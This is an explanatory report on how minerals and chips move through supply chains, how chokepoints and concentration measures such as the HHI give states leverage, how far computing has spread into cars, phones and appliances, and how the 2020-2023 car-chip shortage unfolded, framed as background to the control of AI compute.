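# Computing in everyday devices, dependence on rare earths and advanced chips, and the control of AI

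## What is a supply chokepoint, and how does a mineral become part of a computer?

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of crystalline material, usually silicon, with electronic circuits that process information, store it or control electric current. Computers and phones contain many chips. So do cars, washing machines and factory equipment, where engineers call their use embedded computing because the product's main purpose is not computing. All of these chips come from a long supply chain that begins in mines and chemical plants. Some steps in the chain are chokepoints, which only a handful of firms or a single country can carry out, so losing those suppliers stops production further along. The chips that train and run large AI models come from the same chain, so governments that want to oversee or limit AI have taken an interest in its chokepoints.

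### From quartz to laptop

The silicon in a laptop's processor starts as quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. A smelter heats the quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon metal that is about 99% pure. That is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips, so a chemical plant converts the metal into a volatile compound, distils it to remove contaminants, and converts it back into solid silicon with about one foreign atom per billion or fewer. These steps are examples of refining, which turns mined ore or industrial by-products into metals and compounds pure enough for manufacturers.

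A wafer maker then melts the purified silicon, dips in a seed crystal and slowly draws out one large crystal. Saws slice it into wafers, polished discs up to 30 centimetres across and less than a millimetre thick.

A fabrication plant, or fab, builds the circuits on the wafer. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating (lithography), etch away the unprotected parts, and implant atoms of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this process layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. According to *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026), fabrication takes months, and an advanced fab needs more than $10 billion in capital. The company whose name appears on the chip often owns no fab. It designs the circuits with specialised software and pays a contract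 manufacturer, called a foundry, to produce them.

A finished wafer holds dozens to thousands of identical chips. A packaging plant cuts them apart, mounts each on a base with electrical connections, then seals and tests it. Another factory solders the packaged chips onto a circuit board. An assembly plant fits the board into a case with a screen, a battery and a keyboard, and the finished laptop goes to the shop.

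The charger uses a different mineral. Many compact chargers have chips made of gallium nitride, which wastes less energy as heat than silicon does when it switches current. Gallium has no ore deposits of its own. Akimitsu (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that it occurs as a trace in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and that refiners recover it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina. A plant without the extra recovery equipment produces no gallium. The laptop's speakers contain small, strong magnets that depend on rare earths, a group of seventeen chemically similar metals. A chemical plant has to separate these metals from one another before alloy makers and magnet makers can use them.

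Several supply chains run side by side and meet at the assembly plant, and a laptop needs all of them, so the singular "chain" is slightly misleading. Economists call the steps nearer the mine "upstream" and the steps nearer the buyer "downstream".

### The chips inside

The laptop's processor carries out the instructions in its programs. Its memory chips store data, and some are fast but lose the data when the power goes off, while others are slower but keep it. The laptop also has at least one microcontroller, which is a small computer on a single chip, with its own processor, memory and connections to sensors and switches. A laptop's microcontroller may monitor the keyboard and battery, while a washing machine's controls the drum and valves. Power chips, which handle electricity rather than information, convert voltages and switch motors on and off. The gallium nitride part in the charger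 is a power chip.

Large AI models mostly run on AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic these models use, which is mostly multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU, a descendant of the graphics processor. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the GPU and supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

Chips also differ by the generation of the manufacturing process used to make them. Manufacturers label each generation with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means smaller and more densely packed transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, although the label long ago stopped matching any one measurable feature. Advanced chips, such as AI accelerators and the main processors of new phones, come from the newest processes. Mature chips come from older processes, commonly defined as the 28-nanometre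 generation, which entered production around 2011, and everything before it.

Most chips in cars, appliances and machinery are mature chips, which are older in design but not obsolete. The microcontroller in a washing machine would gain little from smaller transistors, and a power chip that has to withstand hundreds of volts cannot use them. Mature and advanced chips share quartz, refining and wafers, but their fabs use different machines, so a fab built for one kind cannot readily make the other. A country can therefore have plenty of one kind and be short of the other.

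Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Ten thousand accelerators, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days if they ran at full speed throughout, which in practice they never do. Akimitsu describes these dependencies as a stack in which a working AI model needs compute, compute needs chips, and chips need memory, packaging, fabrication tools, electricity and, at the bottom, refined minerals.

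### When is a step a chokepoint?

A step in this chain should count as a chokepoint only if it has few suppliers, its customers have no ready substitute, and lost supply is slow to replace. Many important steps do not meet all three conditions.

Copper is not a supply chokepoint because many countries mine it, even though no laptop works without it. Cobalt, a battery metal, has fewer suppliers but is easier to replace, since carmakers can and do buy batteries with lithium iron phosphate cathodes, which contain no cobalt. The strongest rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. The obvious alternative, a ferrite magnet, has roughly a tenth of the magnetic strength, according to Akimitsu, and an engineer cannot simply swap it into a motor designed for the stronger magnet.

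*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), defines a choke point by a dominant share and the difficulty of finding alternatives. It is also worth checking separately whether a manufacturer's stock would last until replacement supplies arrive. A manufacturer with six months of stock is only inconvenienced if a rival supplier can expand in three months. If it has two weeks of stock and a replacement plant takes years to build, it has to shut down, even if market shares are the same in both cases.

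The number of suppliers is the easiest of these things to measure, and the usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>2</sup>

where each s is one supplier's share in percent. A single supplier gives 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, the maximum. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 25<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500. Because of the squaring, large suppliers dominate the result. A supplier with 90% of the market contributes 8,100 points by itself, while the remaining 10% can add at most 100, and adds almost nothing if many small firms share it.

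Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. For an index of 8,100, that number is about 1.2, even if the market has a dozen suppliers. Akimitsu notes that United States competition authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

How concentrated a supply is depends on whether one counts firms or countries as suppliers. Suppose five refineries of equal size have different owners but are all in one country. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is 2,000 when calculated by firm and 10,000 when calculated by country. A buyer worried about prices might look at the first figure, but one worried about an export ban should look at the second, since one government can stop exports from all five refineries.

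The index also has a more basic limitation, which economists have raised for years. Concentration alone does not prove market power, because the market may be defined wrongly. An index for "magnets" would give a buyer quite different information from an index for "the strongest rare-earth magnets". Akimitsu replies that single production steps, such as refining gallium, are already defined narrowly enough that substitution is hard. That is a reasonable defence for the steps Akimitsu chose, but in making it Akimitsu concedes that someone has to check for substitutes before the index means much. No version of the index measures how long a replacement would take.

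Why worry about losing an input, rather than about paying more for it? Akimitsu answers with a short piece of cost arithmetic. If p is the price of an input, x the quantity that goes into one unit of the product, and C the product's total unit cost, then the input's share of the cost is

θ = px / C

and a small percentage rise in p raises C by θ times that percentage. Say gallium makes up a thousandth of the cost of a chip. If its price triples, the chip costs about 0.2% more, and hardly anyone notices. But if x is unobtainable, there is no chip, whatever the buyer would pay. For cheap and essential inputs the danger lies almost entirely in the missing quantity.

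### How dependence becomes power

The index is partly named after the economist Albert Hirschman, who devised his measure of concentration to study the power of nations, not firms. His book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examines how Nazi Germany arranged trade with its neighbours to gain leverage over them. Hirschman agreed with the standard view that voluntary trade benefits both sides, but he disagreed that this makes trade politically harmless. If one side would suffer far more from a break in trade, the other can exploit the difference.

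Governments seem to seek this kind of power. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) finds that countries whose relations are worsening adjust their trade to gain more of it before the disputes they expect.

Hirschman was mostly thinking about pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, look at networks. They argue that global networks tend to grow lopsided because new participants join the hub that already has the most connections, large operators have lower costs, and experience accumulates at the centre. The businesses involved want efficiency, but a state with authority over the hub can use it as a weapon, even if nobody planned it that way. It can do so in two ways. In the "chokepoint effect", the state cuts an adversary off from the hub. In the "panopticon effect" (named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could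 observe every inmate), it gathers information from whatever passes through the hub.

A state that can watch a network cannot always cut others off from it. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, both to watch transactions and to exclude banks. On the internet, the United States could legally demand information from the big American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. To do that, a state needs control of the hub, legal authority over the firms that run it, and an agency able to use that authority.

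Governments usually restrict the supply of goods through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of an item, material or technology abroad or require a licence for it. Licensing officials who can refuse a shipment can also ask who the final customer is.

Farrell and Newman's argument concerns bank messages and internet traffic, and it may not fully apply to metals and chips. They exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure, and they mention supply chains only as an area where anecdotal evidence points the same way. Their opponents, including the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected dependence to be mutual and lopsided networks to even out as new hubs appeared. Which side is right about a given mineral or machine depends on whether a rival supplier can get started, and how soon.

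*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It models firms that repeatedly order inputs from suppliers abroad. Courts cannot fully enforce the contracts, so a firm stays honest because it fears that a supplier it cheats will refuse its next order. The paper defines a hegemon as a country that can coordinate such refusals across many suppliers, so that a firm that defies the country in one relationship loses all of them.

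Suppose, for example, that access to American chip technology is worth 10 to a company, access to dollar payments is worth 8, and Washington makes a demand that would cost the company 12. Threatening to cut off only one of these would not be enough, but threatening to cut off both puts 18 at risk, so the company gives in. Its choice is voluntary in the sense that it could refuse and take the loss. The measure of the hegemon's power over a target is the most costly demand the target would still accept.

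In this model, the inputs that work best for such threats are widely used, valuable to the buyer and hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues give rare earths, oil and gas as examples of goods that have these properties because of physical constraints. This is only partly true of rare earths. Physics and chemistry explain why no other material makes so strong a magnet, but not why the refineries are where they are, and Akimitsu finds that the ore is more widely spread than the refining.

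In their essay for the IMF, the same economists add that power is not proportional to market share. A hegemon that controls 95% of an input has much more power than one that controls 85%, because at 85% a target country can still buy from others. A rival's growth from 1% to 10% of the world market weakens the hegemon's leverage more than its later gains do, since 10% of world supply may cover most of what one medium-sized country needs.

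Their main example is finance, where the claim is easy to believe because a payment system can take on new banks fairly quickly. But a refinery or fab already running at full capacity has nothing extra to sell, since its 10% goes to existing customers. For physical goods, the useful measure is probably how much capacity a rival has spare or can quickly add, which is another reason to keep time among the tests.

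Using this power also tends to weaken it. Targets that expect coercion build alternatives, as Russia did with its domestic payment system after the first Western sanctions of 2014, and Clayton and colleagues conclude that a hegemon can gain by credibly limiting its own demands. Evidence is hard to collect because a threat that works never has to be carried out, so it doesn't appear in trade statistics. Clayton and colleagues instead used language models to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. Chinese firms, faced with American export controls on semiconductors, reported spending more on research and development at home. Companies choose what to tell their investors, so this evidence shows how firms say they responded and doesn't measure how well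 the response worked.

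## How far has computing spread into everyday devices?

An export ban on chips would not have affected a washing-machine factory in 1970. A small motor in the machine turned a stack of notched discs, which opened and closed the switches for the water, the heater and the drum. Most new machines use a microcontroller instead, so a government that controls the supply of microcontrollers has some leverage over washing-machine manufacturers, though how much depends on how far chips have spread.

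### From calculators to connected cars

Texas Instruments' TMS 1000 was the first microcontroller to sell in large numbers. The company developed it for pocket calculators in the early 1970s and offered it from 1974 to other manufacturers, who paid only a few dollars for each chip and put it into toys and microwave ovens. Carmakers bought chips because American exhaust limits had become hard to meet with carburettors and mechanical ignition. By 1981 General Motors was fitting an engine computer to all the petrol cars it built for the American market.

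Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted how computing would spread further in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article for *Scientific American*. Light switches, thermostats, stereos and ovens already had computers in them. Weiser expected a single room to hold hundreds, from tabs the size of a sticky note to boards the size of a blackboard, all connected to one another. He thought people would stop noticing them, as they had stopped noticing electric motors. He called this vision ubiquitous computing. The number of computers has grown as he expected, though more slowly than he hoped. His prediction that people would stop noticing them was less accurate, since the most successful computer of the following decades was the smartphone, which people often look at throughout the day.

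Network connections spread to everyday devices later than chips did. According to IoT Analytics, a German market-research firm, most industrial equipment stayed off the internet until about 2010, when mobile data became cheap enough to connect machines in bulk. American electricity companies had about 65 million smart meters by 2015, and General Motors passed 16 million connected vehicles in 2021. Objects other than phones and computers that exchange data over a network are usually called the internet of things (IoT). McKendrick (2020) reported in *IoT-Connected Devices Now Outnumber Non-Connected* that these objects had overtaken phones and computers, making up 11.7 billion of the world's 21.7 billion connected devices.

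### Why do the device counts disagree?

IoT Analytics put the number of connected IoT devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, or about two and a half for every person. Its counting rules, set out in *Connected IoT device market update* (2024), exclude phones, computers, tablets and one-way tags such as the RFID labels on shop goods. They also exclude sensors wired to a gateway, so a gateway with 33 smoke detectors behind it counts as one device. The firm found 23.4 billion of these wired sensors and similar parts in 2023, and including them would have more than doubled that year's total of 16.6 billion.

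Analysys Mason, another research firm, gives a far smaller number, just over 4 billion for 2025 (Saunders, 2026, *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*). The firm counts devices on mobile-phone networks and on low-power wide-area networks, which are long-range radio links for things like water meters that send very little data (Mackenzie, 2020, *IoT forecast*). This excludes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, which make up 56% of IoT Analytics' total (IoT Business News, 2025, *State of IoT 2025*). The definition makes sense for a firm that advises network operators, who earn nothing from devices like Bluetooth light bulbs.

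The estimates nearly agree when they cover only devices on mobile networks. IoT Analytics estimated 4.1 billion for 2024, and *Cellular connected IoT devices to hit 6.5bn by 2030* (Rogerson, 2026) reports an estimate of 4.2 billion for the end of 2025 from a third firm, Berg Insight.

Definitions don't explain everything about these estimates. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives almost the same total as IoT Analytics, but counts only 2.4 billion devices on mobile networks. The two firms disagree widely about that number, which is one of the larger parts of the total, and this suggests that their agreement on the total is partly luck.

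Nearly all of the disagreement is about China. Transforma Insights places 54% of the mobile-network devices it counts in China, or about 1.3 billion, and about 1.1 billion elsewhere. Analysys Mason places two thirds of connections in China, or about 2.7 billion, and about 1.3 billion elsewhere. The figures for the rest of the world are similar, given that Analysys Mason also counts low-power networks. IoT Business News credits a single operator, China Mobile, with 44% of the world's mobile IoT connections in 2024, or about 1.8 billion, which is more than Transforma Insights finds in the whole country. Perhaps operators report SIM cards that are no longer in a working device. A figure for connected devices worldwide could therefore be wrong by a billion or more, even without differences in definition.

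Forecasts are even less reliable. IoT Business News cites an early industry forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. All of these counts also leave out products that contain a chip but have no network connection, such as a washing machine with a microcontroller, so they understate how many products depend on chips.

### Counting the chips themselves

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, put worldwide shipments at 1.15 trillion semiconductor units in 2021. That is more than 140 per person, but it includes parts as simple as a single transistor. A narrower count covers only chips based on processor designs licensed from the British company Arm. Arm's customers have shipped more than 350 billion of these over the company's lifetime, and AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings* mentions over 10 billion in one recent quarter. They range from tiny controllers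 to server processors.

Dividing revenue by average price suggests that about 22 billion microcontrollers were sold in 2025. heise online's *Europe's microcontroller market leaders* gives the research firm Omdia's estimate of $22.1 billion in sales that year, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01. The figure is rough because the price was a forecast and the two firms may define microcontrollers differently.

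If the estimate for 2025 is even roughly right, unit sales of microcontrollers have grown only modestly in a decade. Design & Reuse printed figures from the research firm IC Insights showing that 18.6 billion shipped in 2014, about half of them for smartcards such as bank cards. IC Insights forecast 27.3 billion for 2019. A few months later, its *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth* (2015) expected 25.4 billion in 2015 alone. It also expected the average price to fall from 85 cents to 72, but prices have risen, and manufacturers now pay about a dollar for a more capable part.

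Sales in dollars are a poor guide to the spread of computing. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* reports the industry's revenue, but the area of silicon wafers shipped grew by only 5.8% that year, to 12,973 million square inches, or about 8.4 square kilometres, according to SEMI (2026), a trade association for chip manufacturing. TechInsights' *Semiconductor Sales Upgraded Despite Unit Downgrades* (2025) attributes the gap between sales and volumes to expensive AI chips, so the growth in revenue came mostly from data centres.

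Industry estimates usually put the number of chips in a car at about 1,000 to 3,000, with electric and luxury models near the top. The range is wide partly because some counts include every power transistor and others only the more complex chips. According to Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle as the Market Targets US$34 Billion*, carmakers buy few microcontrollers compared with other markets but account for the most microcontroller revenue, because each vehicle needs many and carmakers pay more for reliable ones.

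### Inside a phone and an electric car

The main processor in a high-end iPhone from the mid-2020s combines general computing, graphics and a block for AI arithmetic on one piece of silicon, with the working memory stacked on top. Separate chips store files, connect to the mobile network, handle Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, amplify and filter radio signals, manage the battery, drive the speakers, and sense light and movement. The main processor is an advanced chip, while most of the power, audio and sensor chips are mature ones.

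An early-2020s Tesla Model 3 has a similar mixture on a larger scale. Its driver-assistance computer contains two identical processors designed by Tesla, and another processor runs the central screen. Other chips monitor the voltage of the battery cells, and microcontrollers control pumps, windows, seats and brakes. The inverter, which turns the battery's direct current into alternating current for the motor, uses 24 modules of silicon carbide power chips.

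Both products also depend on the same group of minor metals:

| Material | In the iPhone | In the Model 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Magnets in the speakers, vibration motor, camera and charging ring | Magnets in the drive motor, speakers and small motors |
| Gallium | Radio amplifiers, lasers for face recognition | LED headlamps, radio amplifiers |
| Indium | Transparent conducting layer in the screen | The same layer in the touchscreen |
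| Tantalum | Small capacitors, which smooth the power supply | Capacitors in control units |
| Cobalt | Battery cathode | Battery cathode, in some versions |

The amounts of these materials in a phone range from milligrams to grams. Apple said in 2018 that Daisy, its robot for dismantling old iPhones, could recover 11 kilograms of rare earths and 770 kilograms of cobalt from every 100,000 phones, or about 0.1 grams of rare earths and 8 grams of cobalt per phone. These figures are lower limits, because no recycler recovers everything and later iPhones have larger batteries and more magnets. A phone contains only milligrams of gallium, indium and tantalum.

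The International Energy Agency's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) assumes that a typical electric car contains about half a kilogram of rare earths and 13 kilograms of cobalt. Ten million such cars would need about 5,000 tonnes of rare earths. A billion phones would need about 100 tonnes on Apple's figure, or a few hundred if the true content is several times higher. Phones therefore add little to world demand for rare earths, though phone makers would still suffer if supplies ran out.

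The cobalt figure depends on the battery. The agency assumed a common nickel-based type. Tesla's own nickel-based cells use less cobalt, and Tesla has also sold the Model 3 with lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain none.

### Why put a chip in a simple product?

Building a computer into a device is often the cheapest way to make it. A one-dollar microcontroller replaces a mechanical timer with a motor, gears and contacts that wear out. The manufacturer can also use the same circuit board across a range of washing machines and distinguish the expensive model mainly by its software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

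Once a device has a chip, new features cost little to add, and some need more chips. Yole Group lists digital lighting and adjustable seats among the features that increase the number of chips in cars. Hybrids need extra controllers to coordinate the engine with the electric motor.

Some devices contain chips because the law requires functions that depend on them. Mackenzie names eCall among the policies behind connected cars. The European Union has required eCall in new car models since 2018. It phones the emergency services after a crash, so the car needs a mobile modem and a satellite-positioning receiver. IoT Analytics likewise points to India's target of 250 million smart meters by 2027. Each meter needs a microcontroller, whether or not the household wanted a smart meter.

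Software updates are another reason to build computing into products. A manufacturer that can change a product's program after the sale can fix a fault without a recall and sell new functions to existing owners. But intruders can also exploit the update system. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to deal with security flaws after the sale, which favours chips with enough memory to hold an update and circuits that check whether it is genuine. Once a manufacturer has abandoned its mechanical design, it can't easily go back to it when chips run short.

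### Running AI on the device

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuits, usually inside a device's main processor, that does much the same arithmetic as a data-centre accelerator, but on a far smaller scale and with little power. Apple and Huawei brought NPUs to mainstream phones in 2017. Liu (2026), in *Mobile SoC battle for 2026 centers on NPUs*, finds that the biggest changes in 2026's new phone chips are in their NPUs.

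The available figures for phones cover only those that can run generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures, rather than all phones with a neural processing unit (NPU). Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts these phones at 36% of global shipments in 2025 and forecasts 45% for 2026. Many cheaper phones have an NPU but too little memory for generative models, and the extra memory keeps capable phones above $400 wholesale. Counterpoint Research also expects total phone shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026, so its figures imply that shipments of capable phones will grow by only about 8%.

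Gartner, a research firm, has twice lowered its forecasts of how quickly AI PCs will spread. Gartner (2024) defines an AI PC as one with a neural processing unit, Macs included, and predicted that these would make up 43% of shipments in 2025. Gartner (2025) cut that to 31%, up from 15.6% in 2024, and expected 55% for 2026. After memory prices jumped, Gartner (2026) moved the 50% mark to 2028. Counterpoint Research, which sorts AI laptops into three classes by performance, expected its "AI-advanced" PCs to take about 59% of shipments in 2026. Gartner (2026) also observed that most AI features running on the PC had yet to bring significant productivity gains over AI in the cloud, and that many organisations bought the machines mainly to prepare for future uses.

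Elsewhere, AI hardware is still rare. IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than 1% of connected devices had a dedicated AI accelerator in December 2025. Yole Group expects at least 10% of microcontrollers to have some AI capability by 2028, but this means running small models that recognise a spoken command or the vibration of a worn bearing.

These chips have too little memory and are too slow to run a large language model. A model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, fills about 4 gigabytes if each parameter takes four bits. A well-equipped microcontroller might have one megabyte of working memory, so holding the model would take about 4,000 of them. Producing each word or part of a word takes about two operations per parameter, or about 16 billion operations. At 100 million operations a second, one microcontroller would need almost three minutes per word, even if it had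 enough memory.

At that speed, all 22 billion microcontrollers from 2025 would together perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the microcontrollers would match the raw arithmetic of about 2,200 H100s, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) reports that more than 500 million generative-AI smartphones had been shipped by the third quarter of that year. If each could perform 10 trillion low-precision operations a second, together they would match about 2.5 million H100s at similar precision. But they would be poorly suited to training a large model, because the chips doing that work have to exchange results constantly, and phones run on batteries, overheat under sustained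 load and connect over slow mobile links. Some home computers with far more memory can run strong models on their own, but the typical device in these counts is closer in computing power to a washing machine.

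## Why can a part worth a few cents stop a factory?

Most of the chips in a car are cheap, but the carmaker needs every one of them. A brake controller does not work if it is missing even one diode, a part that lets current flow in only one direction, and the carmaker cannot sell a car without working brakes.

### A price rise and a cutoff

Like gallium in a chip, the rare earths in a car could become far more expensive without raising the car's price much. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2026 that tripling rare-earth prices would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car. That increase is twice what the rare earths cost originally, so they account for about 0.05% of the car's cost, or €15 in a car that costs €30,000. The effect would be much larger for companies earlier in the supply chain. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet, so the same price rise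 would make the magnet 80% more expensive to produce.

A cutoff follows different arithmetic. If a product needs its parts in fixed proportions, the number of units a factory can make is

output = min(x<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>/a<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>/a<sub>n</sub>)

where each x is the quantity of a part that the factory has, each a is the quantity that goes into one unit, and "min" means the smallest number in the list. Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief, who studied how industries depend on one another's products.

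Suppose a factory makes control units for cars, and each unit needs one circuit board, one microcontroller and 12 diodes. The factory has 10,000 boards, 10,000 microcontrollers and 60,000 diodes. It has enough diodes for only 5,000 units, so 5,000 boards and 5,000 microcontrollers go unused. With no diodes, it couldn't make any units. At one cent each, the missing 60,000 diodes would have cost €600. If each missing control unit holds up a €30,000 car, the shortage holds up €150 million worth of cars.

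A buyer in this position would gladly pay a hundred times the usual price. If someone has diodes to sell, that solves the problem, which is one reason ordinary shortages of cheap parts rarely last. But a higher offer does not help if every factory that makes the part is already at full capacity, as buyers of memory chips have recently found, or if a government forbids the sale. China's controls on rare earths in 2025 forced some carmakers to slow or stop their plants, even though the metals make up very little of a car's cost.

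### Why can't the manufacturer buy a different part?

Engineers can redesign almost anything over several years, but the proportions are nearly fixed over a few weeks, largely because carmakers have to test and approve replacement parts. Suppliers often solder simple chips directly onto a larger component, such as a module that manages electric power, and two chips with the same specifications can behave differently in a vehicle. Careful testing is reasonable because these chips go into brakes and airbags. According to Reuters' *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again* (2025), testing can add months to the search for an alternative, and the German supplier Hella faced up to a year of tests and approvals for some replacements.

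Large enough stocks would cover the gap, but carmakers have spent decades reducing theirs. Under just-in-time production, parts arrive shortly before the assembly line needs them, which saves on storage and financing. Bosch, the largest German car-parts supplier, was ordering about €200 million worth of chips a year from Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple semiconductors, according to Reuters. Six months of stock would have tied up €100 million. If financing and storage cost 8% a year, holding that stock would have cost €8 million annually, which Bosch could easily afford. But Bosch buys from thousands of suppliers, and it would have had to guess which of their cheap parts to stockpile or pay to stockpile them all.

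Carmakers often do not know which chips they depend on. They buy finished parts, such as brake controllers, from companies like Bosch, known as tier-1 suppliers. The tier-1 supplier buys the chips, and the chipmaker may send its wafers to another country for packaging. Yole Group's *Under the hood* uses a database of dismantled car components to identify Nexperia parts in products from almost a hundred tier-1 suppliers. Yole Group concludes that every carmaker uses Nexperia parts, and that some may not know it. A carmaker with two suppliers of brake controllers may wrongly think it has a backup if both buy the same diode from the same factory. Akimitsu cites trade research showing that, for this reason, ordinary measures understate exposure to foreign disruptions.

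### How far does a stoppage spread?

The harm done by losing a supplier is hard to measure, because suppliers often fail when their whole industry is doing badly. Natural disasters help to separate the two effects, because they hit suppliers regardless of how the industry is doing. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, used 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion in damage. Listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so the economists could see who supplied whom. They compared the sales growth of companies with a supplier in a disaster area to that of other companies. They left out suppliers within 300 miles of their customers, since the same disaster might have hit both.

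The suppliers' sales growth fell by roughly 3 to 4.5 percentage points. Their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 points, from an average of about 10%, even though these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of the customers' costs. If the damage had passed to customers in proportion to cost, they would have lost about a tenth of a point, so the actual loss was 20 to 30 times as large.

The loss also depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. When the supplier's industry sold specialised goods, its customers' sales growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, about as much as the supplier's own, as would be expected if inputs are used in fixed proportions. When the industry sold standard goods, the effect was close to zero. Barrot and Sauvagnat found the same pattern, with a smaller gap, when they classed suppliers by research spending or by patents.

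The customers did not make up the lost sales later, and their share prices fell by about 1%. The customers' other suppliers lost business too, because a factory stopped by one missing part does not order the rest. For every dollar of sales that the affected suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The study locates each company by its headquarters, although many have plants elsewhere, which probably makes the measured effects too small.

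Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the March 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident through a network of about 750,000 Japanese firms. The disaster devastated part of north-eastern Japan, but the four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. The economists used a credit-reporting agency's lists of suppliers and customers to work out how many links separated firms elsewhere in Japan from the roughly 21,000 in the disaster area.

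| Firms outside the disaster area | Change in sales growth in the following year |
|---|---|
| Customers of firms in the area | −3.8 percentage points |
| Customers of those customers | −2.8 points |
| Suppliers of firms in the area | −3.1 points |
| Suppliers of those suppliers | −2.1 points |

Firms inside the area lost 3.3 points, about as much as their customers elsewhere. Using a model of the whole economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced Japan's growth that year by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the area and the rest of the country, the model's estimate is 0.21 points. Other economists attribute more of the damage to the loss of electricity from nuclear plants, and both explanations can be partly right.

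The strict formula seems to describe the first weeks or months of a disruption better than the whole year after it. Using annual Japanese data, Carvalho and colleagues estimate that firms could partly replace one supplier's goods with another's, but could not make up for missing inputs with more labour or machinery. A year is long enough to approve some replacements. Barrot and Sauvagnat used quarterly data, and their results fit a model in which inputs from different suppliers are very hard to swap.

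With an export ban, unlike an earthquake, a government can choose to cut off the part that is hardest to replace, which would make the damage worse than these averages. But it can also lift the ban overnight, whereas a ruined factory takes months to repair.

### The car-chip shortage of 2020–2023

The earthquake also stopped a Renesas chip factory at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Renesas was a leading maker of microcontrollers for cars. Afterwards, Toyota told its suppliers to stockpile several months' worth of chips. Most other carmakers did not, and they ran short of chips ten years later.

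The shortage began with a forecasting mistake. When the pandemic closed car plants in the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cut their chip orders. Meanwhile, people stuck at home were buying laptops and games consoles, so the foundries gave the freed capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered within months, but when carmakers tried to restore their orders, they had to wait behind other customers for chips that take months to make. They had little bargaining power because chips for cars brought in only about 3% of the 2020 revenue of TSMC, the largest foundry.

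Accidents made the shortage worse. A winter storm in February 2021 cut off power to chip factories in Texas. In March a fire damaged the same Renesas factory at Naka, which took about three months to return to its earlier output. That summer, Covid outbreaks closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia. Toyota's stockpile had kept its factories running for several months, longer than its rivals', but the shortage outlasted it. In August Toyota announced that it would cut September production by 40%.

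The median chip buyer surveyed by the United States Commerce Department held 40 days of stock in 2019 but less than five days by 2021. With so little stock, a one-week delay at a packaging plant in Asia could stop an assembly line in Michigan.

S&P Global Mobility, a research firm, estimated that the shortage kept carmakers from building more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, about 3 million in 2022 and half a million in the first half of 2023. The consultancy AlixPartners put the lost revenue for 2021 at $210 billion. These estimates compare actual production with carmakers' plans, some of which may have been too optimistic, so the true losses could be somewhat smaller.

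Carmakers found some ways to build cars without all the usual chips. General Motors sold cars without heated seats, Peugeot went back to needle speedometers in one of its models, and Ford built pickup trucks without certain modules and parked them until the chips arrived. These methods worked for features that drivers could do without or wait for, but no carmaker could leave out the engine controller.

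Hazarika (2025), in an analysis for S&P Global Mobility, calls this shortage systemic because it affected microcontrollers, analogue chips and foundry capacity at many suppliers at once. Carmakers could not solve it by switching suppliers because the others were short too. The next crisis differed in that it started with one company.

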